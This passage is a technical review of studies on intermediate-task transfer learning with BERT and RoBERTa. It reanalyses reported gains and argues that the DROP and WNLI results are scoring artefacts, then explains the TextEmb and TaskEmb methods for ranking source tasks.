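
The study uses 33 existing datasets, 11 in each of three classes. In classification or regression, the model gives one label or number for a text or a pair of texts. In question answering, it usually picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. In sequence labelling, it gives every word a label. These datasets come up most often below:

| Dataset | Class | What the model has to do | Kind of text | Training examples |
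|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Classification | Say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Image captions | 570,000 |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | Classification | The same | Fiction, letters, telephone calls and others | 393,000 |
| QQP | Classification | Say whether two questions mean the same | Quora | 364,000 |
| QNLI | Classification | Say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Wikipedia | 105,000 |
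| STS-B | Regression | Rate how similar two sentences are in meaning | Mixed | 7,000 |
| MRPC | Classification | Say whether two sentences mean the same | News | 3,700 |
| SQuAD-1 | Question answering | Find the answer in a passage | Wikipedia | 108,000 |
| DROP | Question answering | Answer questions that often need counting or arithmetic | Wikipedia | 77,000 |
| POS-EWT | Sequence labelling | Label each word as a noun, verb and so on | Web pages | 13,000 |

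The classes group tasks by the form of the model's output, so two tasks in the same class may have little else in common. For example, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging whether a film review is positive are both classification tasks.

Vu and colleagues applied intermediate fine-tuning to BERT-base for every pair of source and target tasks in three settings: Full to Full, Full to Limited and Limited to Limited. Full means all of a dataset's training examples, and Limited means 1,000 drawn at random. The 33 sources, 33 targets and three settings make 3,267 combinations. In 99 of them the source and target are the same task, and the tables use those cells for the score without any source.

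Fine-tuning BERT on 1,000 examples gives unstable results, so Vu and colleagues ran each experiment with limited target data 20 times, drawing new examples each time, and reported the mean. The Full to Full tables give one score per pair, with no measure of spread. To save computation, the researchers used the same training settings for every task in a class. All scores are from development sets.

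### Gains within and between classes

The paper's summary table gives relative transfer gains in per cent:

| Setting | Source class | Target: classification or regression | Target: question answering | Target: sequence labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full to Full | Classification or regression | 6.3 (11) | 3.4 (10) | 0.3 (10) |
| | Question answering | 3.2 (10) | 9.5 (11) | 0.3 (9) |
| | Sequence labelling | 5.3 (8) | 2.5 (10) | 0.5 (11) |
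| Full to Limited | Classification or regression | 56.9 (11) | 36.8 (10) | 2.0 (10) |
| | Question answering | 44.3 (11) | 63.3 (11) | 5.3 (11) |
| | Sequence labelling | 45.6 (11) | 39.2 (6) | 20.9 (11) |
| Limited to Limited | Classification or regression | 23.7 (11) | 7.3 (11) | 1.1 (11) |
| | Question answering | 37.3 (11) | 49.3 (11) | 4.2 (11) |
| | Sequence labelling | 29.3 (10) | 30.0 (8) | 10.2 (11) |

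In the Full to Limited setting, the cell for question-answering sources and classification targets reads 44.3 (11). The 11 is the number of targets that gained from at least one source, and 44.3% is their average relative gain. Vu and colleagues computed each target's gain using only the question-answering source that gave it the highest score. For QNLI, that source was SQuAD-1, which raised accuracy from 62.4 to 86.9, a gain of 39%. According to the caption, each average covers all the targets in a class, but the printed figures match averages over only the targets that gained.

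Each cell in the table therefore describes the best source, which a practitioner would know only after trying them all. Other sources can lower the score a lot. With 1,000 examples of SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, BERT scored 77.5. Ten of the 11 sequence-labelling sources lowered that to between 54.9 and 68.5. The other, which involves finding names, raised it to 77.8, so SST-2 counts in the table as a target that gained.

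Transfer within a class gave an average gain of 5.4% in the Full to Full setting and 47.0% in Full to Limited. Some of that difference arises because the gains are percentages of the starting score, which was lower in Full to Limited. But small datasets also had the largest gains in points when all the data was available. The score on RTE, an entailment task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) with 2,500 examples, rose by 17.0 points, while the score on SNLI, with 570,000, rose by 0.5.

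Sequence labelling gained little in the Full to Full setting partly because 10 of its 11 tasks already scored above 89. At scores this high, a useful improvement can look trivial when measured as a relative gain. For instance, the score for splitting sentences into phrases rose from 97.1 to 98.0 after training on a related grammatical task. This is a relative gain of only 0.9%, but it closes nearly a third of the gap to a perfect score.

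More surprisingly, Vu et al. claim that transfer between classes often succeeds too. Across the 18 out-of-class cells, at least one source helped in 178 of 198 cases, though the best of 11 noisy scores will often beat the baseline by luck. Out-of-class gains were usually smaller than in-class ones.

Some of these successes are easy to understand. QNLI's creators made it by converting SQuAD's questions into a classification task, so a model that has learnt to find answers in SQuAD has learnt most of what QNLI requires. SQuAD-1 was a much better source for QNLI than any classification task, the best of which reached 77.1. SQuAD-1 and QNLI are in different task classes, but their text and content are alike, so similarity correctly predicts this transfer.

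DROP is the paper's main example of a success that is hard to explain. With 1,000 examples, BERT scored 19.4 on DROP, but it scored 60.0, a relative gain of 209%, when Vu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in web text (POS-EWT). Learning to label parts of speech seems unlikely to help that much with arithmetic questions, and BERT scored only 22.4 when it trained on all 77,000 DROP examples, so the result needs checking before it counts as evidence of learning.

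### Source size

Vu and colleagues propose four factors to explain which sources help: the amount of source data, task similarity, domain similarity and task complexity.

In the Full to Full setting, the best sources tended to be large. MNLI or SNLI was best for six of the 11 classification targets. (The paper gives seven, perhaps because the two tie on RTE.) In Full to Limited, one of the two was best for only four targets, and STS-B, with 7,000 examples, was best for both MRPC and QQP. Vu and colleagues conclude that source size matters less when the target has little data.

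The tables support this less well than the count suggests, because QQP, the third-largest classification dataset, was the best source for another three targets in the Full to Limited setting. One of the three largest datasets was therefore still the best source for seven of the 11 targets.

Datasets also differ in ways other than size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The Full to Limited and Limited to Limited settings allow a cleaner test because they use the same source tasks with different amounts of data. With only 1,000 source examples, the average in-class gain fell from 56.9% to 23.7% for classification, from 63.3% to 49.3% for question answering and from 20.9% to 10.2% for sequence labelling. More source data helped, but 1,000 examples were often enough for some gain.

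### Task similarity

The paper's main evidence for task similarity is that STS-B, MRPC and QQP, which all involve comparing the meanings of two sentences, are good sources for one another. These are their scores in the Full to Limited setting, with two other sources for comparison:

| Source | Target: MRPC | Target: QQP | Target: STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 25.7 | 29.9 |
| MRPC | – | 54.2 | 71.2 |
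| QQP | 83.5 | – | 67.4 |
| STS-B | 84.6 | 67.5 | – |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| SQuAD-1 | 83.4 | 47.8 | 72.1 |

For each of MRPC, QQP and STS-B, the best classification or regression source was one of the other two tasks. But MNLI was nearly as good a source for MRPC and QQP, and SQuAD-1, a question-answering task, was as good a source as MRPC for STS-B. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on using such a closely related source.

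MNLI and SNLI provide stronger evidence for the role of task similarity. With 1,000 SNLI examples, BERT scored 46.7. Training on MNLI first raised that to 79.5, while QQP, a dataset of similar size, raised it only to 56.4. Training on SNLI first raised the MNLI score from 38.7 to 70.3, while QQP raised it to 52.4. Both tasks test entailment but use different kinds of text, so task similarity must account for much of the advantage. The advantage disappeared when the source task had only 1,000 examples. MNLI then raised the SNLI score to 49.3, while STS-B raised it to 51.8. BERT learns very little about entailment from 1,000 MNLI examples, so it has little to transfer.

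The results for sequence labelling are mixed. Vu and colleagues point out that the best source for POS-EWT is the only other part-of-speech task, POS-PTB, which uses text from the Penn Treebank. But POS-EWT was not the best source for POS-PTB. With POS-PTB as the limited target, POS-EWT gave a score of 88.5, while semantic tagging, a different task on different text, gave 92.6. This may be partly because POS-EWT is a third the size of the semantic tagging dataset. With 1,000 examples from each source, the scores were closer, at 88.7 and 89.6.

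### Domain similarity

Vu and colleagues call domain similarity an important factor, "especially apparent" in question answering, and note that SQuAD and several other datasets in this class use text from Wikipedia. They don't compare Wikipedia sources with other sources directly, but their tables make this possible. Here the target is SQuAD-1 with 1,000 training examples, on which BERT scored 26.8 without a source:

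| Source | Kind of text | Score, full source data | Score, 1,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-2 | Wikipedia | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| NewsQA | News | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 78.4 | 59.4 |
| DuoRC-s | Wikipedia and IMDB | 78.3 | 59.5 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 73.0 | 28.5 |
| WikiHop | Wikipedia | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| ComQA | Web snippets | 39.6 | 30.0 |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia | 26.6 | 32.4 |

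SQuAD-2 came first with full data, but it shares training questions with SQuAD-1. Among the other sources, NewsQA was the best in both columns, ahead of all those that use Wikipedia. BoolQ uses Wikipedia, but its questions are yes-or-no, and training on all of it made no difference. What the model has to do with the passage seems to matter more here than where the passage comes from.

The Limited to Limited results show the same pattern for other targets. NewsQA was the best source for five question-answering tasks, including HotpotQA and both versions of DuoRC. It was also a better source than SQuAD-1 for QNLI (77.6 to 73.9), even though QNLI's text comes from SQuAD.

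Domain may still affect transfer. NewsQA is only one dataset, and its other strengths may outweigh any harm from its different text. An experiment would have to change the text and keep the task fixed to isolate the effect of domain. But the success of the Wikipedia datasets is weak evidence that domain similarity helps, because a news dataset does better.

### Task complexity, and no single factor

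In the Limited to Limited setting, every source has at most 1,000 examples, so dataset size can't explain much of the difference between sources. STS-B was the best source for six of the 11 classification and regression targets, including four entailment tasks. The entailment tasks MNLI and SNLI were best for only two. Vu and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the source task may matter, and that predicting a number might teach a model more than choosing a label.

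STS-B is the only task in the study whose answer is a number, so this explanation cannot be tested separately from the dataset's other peculiarities. The results for WNLI also count against it. WNLI is a yes-or-no task about what pronouns refer to, with 634 training examples. As a source it was almost as good as STS-B. It raised SNLI to 51.6, compared with 51.8 for STS-B, and SciTail, an entailment task about school science, to 78.5, compared with 79.3. BERT got only 44% of the WNLI answers right, so a model can evidently benefit from a source task that it has failed to learn.

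Vu et al. conclude that no single factor predicts the gain from transfer in all settings, and they add that unknown factors may play a role. They turn to ranking source tasks automatically, using vectors that represent each dataset's text (TextEmb) or task (TaskEmb).

### Source tasks that require inference

Another large study from 2020 looked for a common feature among good sources. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, tested 11 sources and ten targets with RoBERTa-large, a much stronger model than BERT-base. They ran each combination three times. The table gives the average change in target score, in points:

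| Source | What the model has to do | Training examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Infer causes and effects of events in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of an event | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions using everyday knowledge | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| MNLI | Judge entailment | 392,702 | +0.7 |
| SciTail | Judge entailment in school science | 23,596 | +0.2 |
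| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL | Answer questions about the verbs in a sentence | 44,837 | −1.3 |
| QAMR | Answer questions about all the words in a sentence | 73,561 | −1.8 |
| QQP | Say whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | Reason about social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG | Label each word's grammatical role | 38,015 | −9.9 |

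Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring complex reasoning and inference tend to make the best sources. The top of the table fits this well, but SocialIQA was one of the worst sources even though it also requires commonsense reasoning, which they call a surprising exception. Dataset size doesn't explain the order, since CommonsenseQA is the smallest dataset and QQP the second largest. When they varied the amount of source data for five of the tasks, they found no consistent effect.

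The results also depend on the model. Both studies used RTE as a target with all its training data. MNLI raised BERT-base's score by 17.0 points and RoBERTa-large's by only 3.1, from a much higher starting point. CCG, a sequence-labelling task, raised BERT-base's score by 1.1 points but lowered RoBERTa-large's by 18.2. Successful transfer between task classes with a weaker model is therefore a poor predictor of transfer with a stronger one.

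Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that forgetting explains part of the pattern. They fine-tuned the models on 25 further tasks that each test a narrow skill. Target scores correlated with scores on detecting altered sentences, such as those with one word replaced. These tests closely resemble masked language modelling, and for two of them the correlation came almost entirely from sources that did harm. A good source may therefore be one that does little damage to what the model learnt in pretraining, and reasoning may matter less.

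### HellaSwag without the reasoning

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, tested the reasoning explanation by removing the reasoning from HellaSwag. Each HellaSwag example describes the start of an event and offers four continuations. A person wrote the right one, and a language model generated the other three. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on HellaSwag, chose correctly 84.8% of the time. It still scored 65.0% when Chang and Lu deleted the start of the event, compared with 25% for guessing, because it had partly learnt to recognise machine-written text.

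They then made two source tasks that require only this. The first was HellaSwag with the start of every event deleted. For the second, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half and had GPT-2, an early text generator, write three false second halves for each. They compared these two sources with ordinary HellaSwag on several targets, running 36 combinations of training settings and random seeds for each pair of source and target.

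Both artificial tasks helped about as much as HellaSwag. This was true even for MedNLI, an entailment task on clinical notes, though neither artificial task contains medical text or asks about entailment. On the three targets where Chang and Lu varied the amount of source data, 2,000 examples of the first task were enough to give noticeable gains. So a source can help without resembling the target in domain or task.

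One likely reason is that fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset is unstable and sometimes fails completely, leaving the model close to chance. Suppose 31 of 36 runs score 85 and the other five score 50. The average is 80.1, and a source task that only prevents the failures raises it by almost five points without improving the best run. In Chang and Lu's experiments, the gain in the best score shrank as the amount of target data grew, while the gain in the average remained. Phang and colleagues had also found fewer failed runs after intermediate fine-tuning.

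This probably affects Vu and colleagues' results with limited target data, which are averages over 20 runs. On QQP, BERT averaged 25.7 without a source, with a standard deviation of 25.1, which means many runs must have scored near zero. After training on STS-B, the average was 67.5 and the standard deviation only 1.4. Much of that gain may come from preventing failed runs, which any source that stabilises training could do.

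Stability doesn't explain all of the results, because the content of the source task also mattered. Chang and Lu also tried a version of HellaSwag in which the false endings were shuffled words, and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Both raised the average scores on MedNLI and on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but the best scores barely changed or fell. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, they lowered the best score by 3.5 and 3.8 points.

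Chang and Lu suggest that the useful sources teach RoBERTa to gather the meaning of a whole text into the single vector that the output layer reads, which masked language modelling doesn't train it to do. They call this an unverified hypothesis and acknowledge that their artificial tasks may still involve some reasoning. An earlier result from Phang and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support. One of their four source tasks was to tell real sentences from ones with a few pairs of words swapped. Training on this task lowered BERT's average on the GLUE development sets from 80.8 to 77.4 but raised that of GPT, GPT-2's predecessor, from 75.4 to 76.6. Unlike GPT's pretraining, BERT's had already trained such a vector, by having the model judge whether one sentence follows another. But swapped words are closer to Chang and Lu's shuffled endings, which didn't help RoBERTa much, than to their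 machine-written endings, which did.

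## How well the out-of-class results hold up

DROP has the largest relative gains between classes in the study, and Vu and colleagues cite its gain from part-of-speech tagging in their abstract. The appendix has enough detail to check this result, and BERT almost certainly did not get better at answering DROP's questions.

### DROP: the worse the reader, the higher the score

BERT's score on DROP rose from 19.4 to 60.0 after training on POS-EWT, and the standard deviation over runs fell from 11.8 to 4.0. A score of 60.0 would have been remarkable at the time. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reported 33.4 for the larger version of BERT and 49.2 for a new model designed to count, add and subtract, both with tens of thousands of training examples.

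The appendix also gives scores for "frozen" BERT, where training changes only the output layer. This table compares DROP with four other question-answering datasets:

| Target | Frozen BERT, all target data | Fine-tuned BERT, all target data | Fine-tuned BERT, 1,000 examples | The same, after POS-EWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-1 | 13.0 | 87.9 | 26.8 | 14.2 |
| NewsQA | 10.6 | 64.1 | 28.8 | 16.9 |
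| HotpotQA | 7.0 | 67.9 | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| DuoRC-s | 5.8 | 63.3 | 38.9 | 20.4 |
| DROP | 54.1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 60.0 |

The first four rows make sense. Frozen BERT can hardly find answers, full fine-tuning works well, and part-of-speech tagging makes BERT worse at finding answers. On DROP the pattern is reversed, and the two models that do badly elsewhere get the high scores.

The same reversal appears across all 11 sequence-labelling sources, where the NewsQA and DROP scores have a correlation of −0.86. Semantic tagging and the two part-of-speech tasks lowered NewsQA the most, to between 15.7 and 16.9, and raised DROP to about 60. Conj, a task about phrases joined by words like "and", left both scores nearly unchanged, with NewsQA at 28.3 and DROP at 20.7. If tagging taught BERT something useful about reading, it's hard to see why the sources that help on DROP should be the ones that lower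 NewsQA the most.

### Credit for not answering

The likely cause is a mismatch between training and evaluation. BERT answers a question by pointing to a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. Many DROP answers are numbers that the reader has to work out, so they don't appear in the passage. Vu and colleagues trained only on the questions whose answer is a span but evaluated on the entire development set. (They list DROP's size as 77,000 examples, which is the full training set, so the model that scored 22.4 had trained on far fewer.)

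Vu and colleagues took this practice from *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019), a study of transfer between question-answering datasets. Talmor and Berant's BERT model always outputs a span, so it gets questions with other kinds of answers wrong. Its exact-match score on DROP was 17.9%. But the paper's code repository, the Allen Institute for AI's *MultiQA*, also offers DROP in the format of SQuAD 2.0, for use with the software library that Vu and colleagues used. SQuAD 2.0 (called SQuAD-2 above), which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), mixes ordinary questions with ones that the passage doesn't answer, for which the correct response is to abstain.

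If the DROP file marks every question without a span as unanswerable, a model that always abstains would get all of those questions right. Dua and colleagues found no matching span for 45% of the training questions. Talmor and Berant kept 33,573 of the 77,409, leaving out 57%, perhaps because they were stricter about numbers that happen to occur in the passage. In the development set, 62% of the answers are numbers. Based on the last two figures, a model that always abstains would score roughly 57 to 62. The highest DROP score in the appendix, 61.0, falls within that range.

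Several other results fit this explanation:

- On SQuAD-2, BERT with 1,000 examples scored 50.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it scored the same after training on almost any sequence-labelling task. About half of SQuAD-2's development questions are unanswerable, so this is the score for always abstaining.
- SQuAD-2 was a better source for DROP than SQuAD-1, at 26.0 compared with 16.8. The two use the same kind of text, but only SQuAD-2 teaches a model to abstain.
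- With 1,000 examples from each source, the best question-answering source for DROP was BoolQ, at 49.1. As a source, BoolQ did little for most of the other datasets.
- After training on STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, BERT averaged 40.1 on DROP with a standard deviation of 20.6. Twenty runs would give about that result if half of them abstained nearly always and the rest seldom did.

This is still an inference, because Vu et al. say only that they report F1 for question answering, not how they scored an abstention on DROP. Dua et al.'s version of F1 measures word overlap and is zero when the numbers don't match, so an empty answer should score zero. The models' predictions or the original scoring code would settle this.

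It is also unclear why a model trained only on answerable questions would abstain so often. The training code is one possible reason. Standard BERT code cuts long passages into overlapping windows, and when a window doesn't contain the answer, it trains the model to point to a marker at the start of the input, which counts as abstaining. A model that can't find an answer might then point to that marker.

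Vu and colleagues note that full fine-tuning beats a frozen model on most tasks but not on DROP or WNLI, "possibly because of their adversarial nature". DROP is adversarial because its question writers could submit only questions that an older model, BiDAF, got wrong. That makes the questions harder, which could explain a low score for fine-tuned BERT. It doesn't explain how frozen BERT, which scores 13.0 on SQuAD-1, could reach 54.1 on DROP's harder questions.

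### WNLI: eight questions

WNLI, the small yes-or-no task about pronouns, has a similar problem, although its scoring rule is not in doubt. BERT scored 45.1 with all of WNLI's training data. POS-EWT was again the best out-of-class source and raised the score to 56.3, a relative gain of 25%. But frozen BERT also scored 56.3 after each of its three passes through the training data.

WNLI's development set has only 71 examples, and 40 of them have the more common label. A model that always gives that label scores 56.3. The gain from part-of-speech tagging is eight more correct answers, and BERT could have got them the same way. None of the 32 possible sources beat 56.3 in any of the three data settings.

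Vu et al.'s explanation works better for WNLI. Some of its development examples reuse a sentence from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training set will get them wrong. BERT's score fell during further training, from 52.1 after one pass to 46.5 and then 45.1. A source task that slowed this memorising would raise the score without teaching BERT anything about pronouns.

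### Recomputing the averages

The summary table gives an average relative gain of 39.2% for transfer from sequence labelling to question answering in the Full to Limited setting. The next table breaks this number down, using the best of the 11 sequence-labelling sources for each target:

| Target | Without a source | Best source | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 19.4 | 60.0 | 209.3% |
| HotpotQA | 23.3 | 25.7 | 10.3% |
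| SQuAD-1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 8.2% |
| CQ | 30.7 | 32.8 | 6.8% |
| WikiHop | 25.5 | 25.7 | 0.8% |
| SQuAD-2 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 0.0% |
| BoolQ | 62.2 | 62.2 | 0.0% |
| DuoRC-s | 38.9 | 38.8 | −0.3% |
| ComQA | 39.1 | 38.9 | −0.5% |
| DuoRC-p | 41.6 | 41.2 | −1.0% |
| NewsQA | 28.8 | 28.3 | −1.7% |

Vu and colleagues count six targets as gaining. Five have a visible gain, and the sixth must be SQuAD-2 or BoolQ, with a gain too small to show at one decimal place. The six gains total 235%, which gives the printed average of 39.2%. The average over all 11 targets is 21%. Without DROP, the average over the other ten is about 2%, and even that uses the best source for each target.

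In the Limited to Limited setting, the printed average of 30.0% also falls, to 22% over all 11 targets and 3% without DROP. WNLI has a smaller effect on transfer from sequence labelling to classification with full data. The printed average of 5.3% covers eight targets, and it falls to 3.8% over all 11 and 1.6% without WNLI.

The other cells are less fragile, though a few large percentages dominate some of them. The median, which is the gain for the middle target of the 11, shows this. These are the out-of-class results for Full to Limited:

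| Transfer | Printed average | Average over all 11 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering to classification | 44% | 44% | 34% |
| Sequence labelling to classification | 46% | 46% | 14% |
| Classification to question answering | 37% | 34% | 10% |
| Sequence labelling to question answering | 39% | 21% | 0% |
| Question answering to sequence labelling | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Classification to sequence labelling | 2% | 2% | 1% |

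In the reported averages, sequence-labelling tasks look about as useful for classification as question-answering tasks, but the median is 14% for sequence labelling and 34% for question answering. Most of the sequence-labelling average comes from three targets, CoLA, STS-B and QQP, where BERT without a source task had a very low or unstable score.

### The best of eleven

Taking the best source for each target also inflates the results, even when the scoring is sound. If no source had any effect, the score without a source and the 11 scores with one would be 12 draws from the same distribution, and the score without a source would be highest only one time in 12. At least one source would therefore appear to help in 11 cases out of 12, or roughly 180 of the study's 198 out-of-class cases, compared with the 178 actually observed.

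Many of the sources clearly helped or did harm. But the number of targets with at least one helpful source, which the summary table gives in every cell, is not evidence of transfer by itself.

Chance can also produce large percentage gains. If 11 scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean. On CoLA, the grammaticality task, BERT with 1,000 examples averaged 4.7, with a standard deviation of 8.2 across runs. An average of 20 such runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the best of 11 sources that have no effect should score about 2.9 points too high, a 62% gain over 4.7. The best question-answering source for CoLA was BoolQ, with a gain of 64%.

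Researchers could avoid this bias by picking the best source using half the runs and measuring its gain on the other half, or by reporting the average over all sources.

### Gains that survive

Some of the out-of-class gains are much too large for either problem to explain. These are from the Full to Limited setting, with standard deviations over runs:

| Source | Target | What the target involves | Without the source | With the source |
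|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-1 | QNLI | Saying whether a sentence answers a question | 62.4 ± 9.5 | 86.9 ± 0.6 |
| SQuAD-1 | NER | Finding names in news | 77.4 ± 1.5 | 84.2 ± 1.7 |
| SQuAD-1 | Conj | Finding the phrases that a conjunction joins | 73.3 ± 1.6 | 77.6 ± 1.0 |
| QNLI | SQuAD-1 | Finding answers in Wikipedia passages | 26.8 ± 6.0 | 57.1 ± 3.3 |
| QNLI | DuoRC-s | Finding answers in film plots | 38.9 ± 3.3 | 50.7 ± 1.8 |

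The gains on QNLI and NER are more than ten times their standard errors, so picking the best of 11 sources could account for only a small part of them.

More stable training explains some of the QNLI result. Without a source task, the standard deviation was 9.5, which suggests that some runs failed, and all 22 out-of-class sources raised the average. But sources with no obvious connection to QNLI, such as the grammatical tasks, raised it only to between 68 and 73. That is probably close to what BERT scores with 1,000 QNLI examples when training goes well. SQuAD-1 added another 14 points, as expected for a source that shares QNLI's text and questions.

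NER is a better example of transfer between unlike tasks. SQuAD-1 has Wikipedia text and one answer span per question, while NER has news text and a label on every word. NER scores without a source task were fairly stable, so failed runs can't explain the gain from SQuAD-1. SQuAD-2, DROP, DuoRC-s and NewsQA also raised the NER score to between 81.0 and 83.7, and HotpotQA raised it to 82.0 with only 1,000 source examples. Many answers in these question-answering datasets are names of people, places and organisations, so a model that learns to pick them out has probably learnt part of the NER task. If so, the two tasks have more in common than their classes indicate.

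SQuAD-1 is a useful source in general. With limited target data, it raised the scores for nine of the 11 classification and regression tasks and ten of the 11 sequence-labelling tasks. The average gain across all 11 sequence-labelling tasks was 2.9 points. This evidence is less open to selection bias because it follows a single source across all targets. Transfer from sequence labelling to question answering worked much less well. POS-EWT raised only two of the 11 question-answering scores, one of which was DROP's, and lowered seven.

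Most of these benefits depend on having few target labels. With all the target data, SQuAD-1 changed the QNLI score from 91.4 to 91.3 and the NER score from 94.7 to 94.8. The clearest exception is RTE, whose full training set is small. Ten of the 11 question-answering sources raised its score from 60.6, and DROP raised it the most, to 70.4. Each of these scores comes from a single run, and they all share one baseline run without a source, so an unusually low baseline could make every source appear to help. But averages over 20 runs with 1,000 RTE examples show a similar pattern. All 11 question-answering sources raised the score from 54.7, and DROP was again the best, at 63.6.

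## Ranking source tasks by text similarity and by task similarity

Finding the best source task by trial takes 32 rounds of intermediate fine-tuning for every target in Vu et al.'s collection, so they wanted a way to rank sources without transfer experiments. They turn each dataset into a vector and rank the sources by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the target's. They built one kind of vector from the texts alone (TextEmb) and another from the task (TaskEmb), so their results are the closest the paper comes to a direct comparison of domain similarity and task similarity.

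### Two vectors for a dataset

TextEmb is the average of BERT's word vectors over all of a dataset's inputs. In question answering, each input is a question joined with its passage.

TaskEmb takes more work. Vu and colleagues first fine-tune BERT on the task, then run the training set through the model again. For each example they measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer would change if each parameter moved slightly. They square these gradients and average them over the *n* examples:

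$$F_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j} \right)^2$$

A large $F_j$ means the model's answers on this task depend heavily on parameter *j*. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, which would be about 12 quadrillion entries for BERT-base, so Vu and colleagues keep only the diagonal.

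Two tasks have similar TaskEmb vectors if they depend on the same parameters. But TaskEmb squares each gradient, which removes its sign. If one task requires a parameter to increase and another requires it to decrease, gradients of −3 and 3 both become 9, and the tasks look similar on that parameter. The dot product that Dery and colleagues used to weight unlabelled text keeps the sign, as do later methods that use gradients to choose individual training examples.

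Cosine similarity also gives two tasks the same score whichever one is the source, although transfer need not be equal in both directions. With full training data, fine-tuning BERT on MNLI first raised its RTE score by 17.0 points, while fine-tuning on RTE first raised its MNLI score by 0.2. Vu and colleagues leave asymmetric measures to future work.

BERT has several kinds of component, such as word embeddings and attention layers, and each gives its own TaskEmb vector and its own ranking. Vu and colleagues merge the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, in which a source with ranks $r_1$ to $r_c$ in *c* rankings gets the score

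$$\text{RRF} = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{1}{60 + r_i}$$

A source task ranked 1st in one list and 9th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/69, or 0.0309. A source task ranked 4th in both scores 0.0313, so it ranks higher overall. Vu et al. use the same formula to combine TextEmb with TaskEmb.

### Two ways to score a ranking

The simpler measure is the average rank, across targets, that a method gives to the source that turned out best. Random guessing would average 5.5 among the ten sources from the target's own class and 16.5 among all 32 sources.

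This measure doesn't reflect how much the best source matters. With all the data, the ten classification and regression sources gave QQP scores between 86.4 and 87.5. CoLA came first, 0.4 points ahead of the next source, but each score is from one run, so its lead may be noise. A method that ranks CoLA last for QQP still gets the worst possible result on this measure.

The second measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), comes from research on search engines and scores the whole ranking:

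$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{2^{rel_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG of the predicted ranking}}{\text{DCG of the perfect ranking}}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the target score obtained with the source in position *i*. A perfect ranking scores 100%. Because the target score is an exponent, each extra point doubles a source's weight, so a source five points better counts 32 times as much. When one source is far ahead of the rest, NDCG depends almost entirely on where the method ranked it. The score is 100% for first place, about 50% for third and 33% for seventh. When the sources hardly differ, almost any order scores well. On sequence labelling with full data, every method scored above 90%.

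### Results against chance

This table gives the average rank of the best source, first among the ten from the target's class and then among all 32. Lower is better.

| Targets | Setting | Dataset size | TextEmb | TaskEmb | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 5.5 / 16.5 | 5.5 / 16.5 | 5.5 / 16.5 | 5.5 / 16.5 |
| Classification or regression | Full to Full | 3.6 / 8.5 | 5.2 / 13.1 | 2.8 / 6.2 | 2.6 / 5.6 |
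| | Full to Limited | 3.8 / 9.8 | 3.5 / 8.6 | 3.4 / 8.2 | 3.3 / 8.2 |
| | Limited to Limited | – | 4.8 / 13.2 | 4.2 / 11.6 | 4.2 / 11.4 |
| Question answering | Full to Full | 3.2 / 13.8 | 4.1 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 6.5 | 3.2 / 5.4 |
| | Full to Limited | 2.3 / 13.6 | 2.7 / 4.1 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 2.2 / 3.6 |
| | Limited to Limited | – | 4.1 / 7.6 | 3.6 / 7.5 | 3.6 / 7.0 |
| Sequence labelling | Full to Full | 7.9 / 19.2 | 3.7 / 10.4 | 3.4 / 9.6 | 3.3 / 9.6 |
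| | Full to Limited | 4.3 / 20.3 | 3.9 / 8.5 | 2.7 / 4.4 | 2.7 / 4.2 |
| | Limited to Limited | – | 5.0 / 10.1 | 2.5 / 5.5 | 2.5 / 5.3 |

Each figure covers only 11 targets. An average of 11 random ranks has a standard deviation of about 0.9 with 10 sources and 2.8 with 32, so many of the differences between methods are small enough to be due to chance.

On classification with full data, TextEmb's 5.2 is indistinguishable from guessing. TaskEmb did clearly better at 2.8, but choosing the largest dataset gave 3.6. On question answering with limited target data and all 32 sources, TextEmb (4.1) and TaskEmb (4.0) were nearly equal and far better than dataset size (13.6). TaskEmb's most convincing win was on sequence labelling with limited source and target data, at 2.5 compared with 5.0. Its NDCG was also higher there, at 82.1% compared with 67.2%.

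Vu and colleagues conclude that task similarity is a robust predictor of transfer. TaskEmb was ahead of TextEmb in every row of the table, but its advantage varies a great deal. Outside sequence labelling, it is large only for classification with full data.

### Why text similarity worked for some classes

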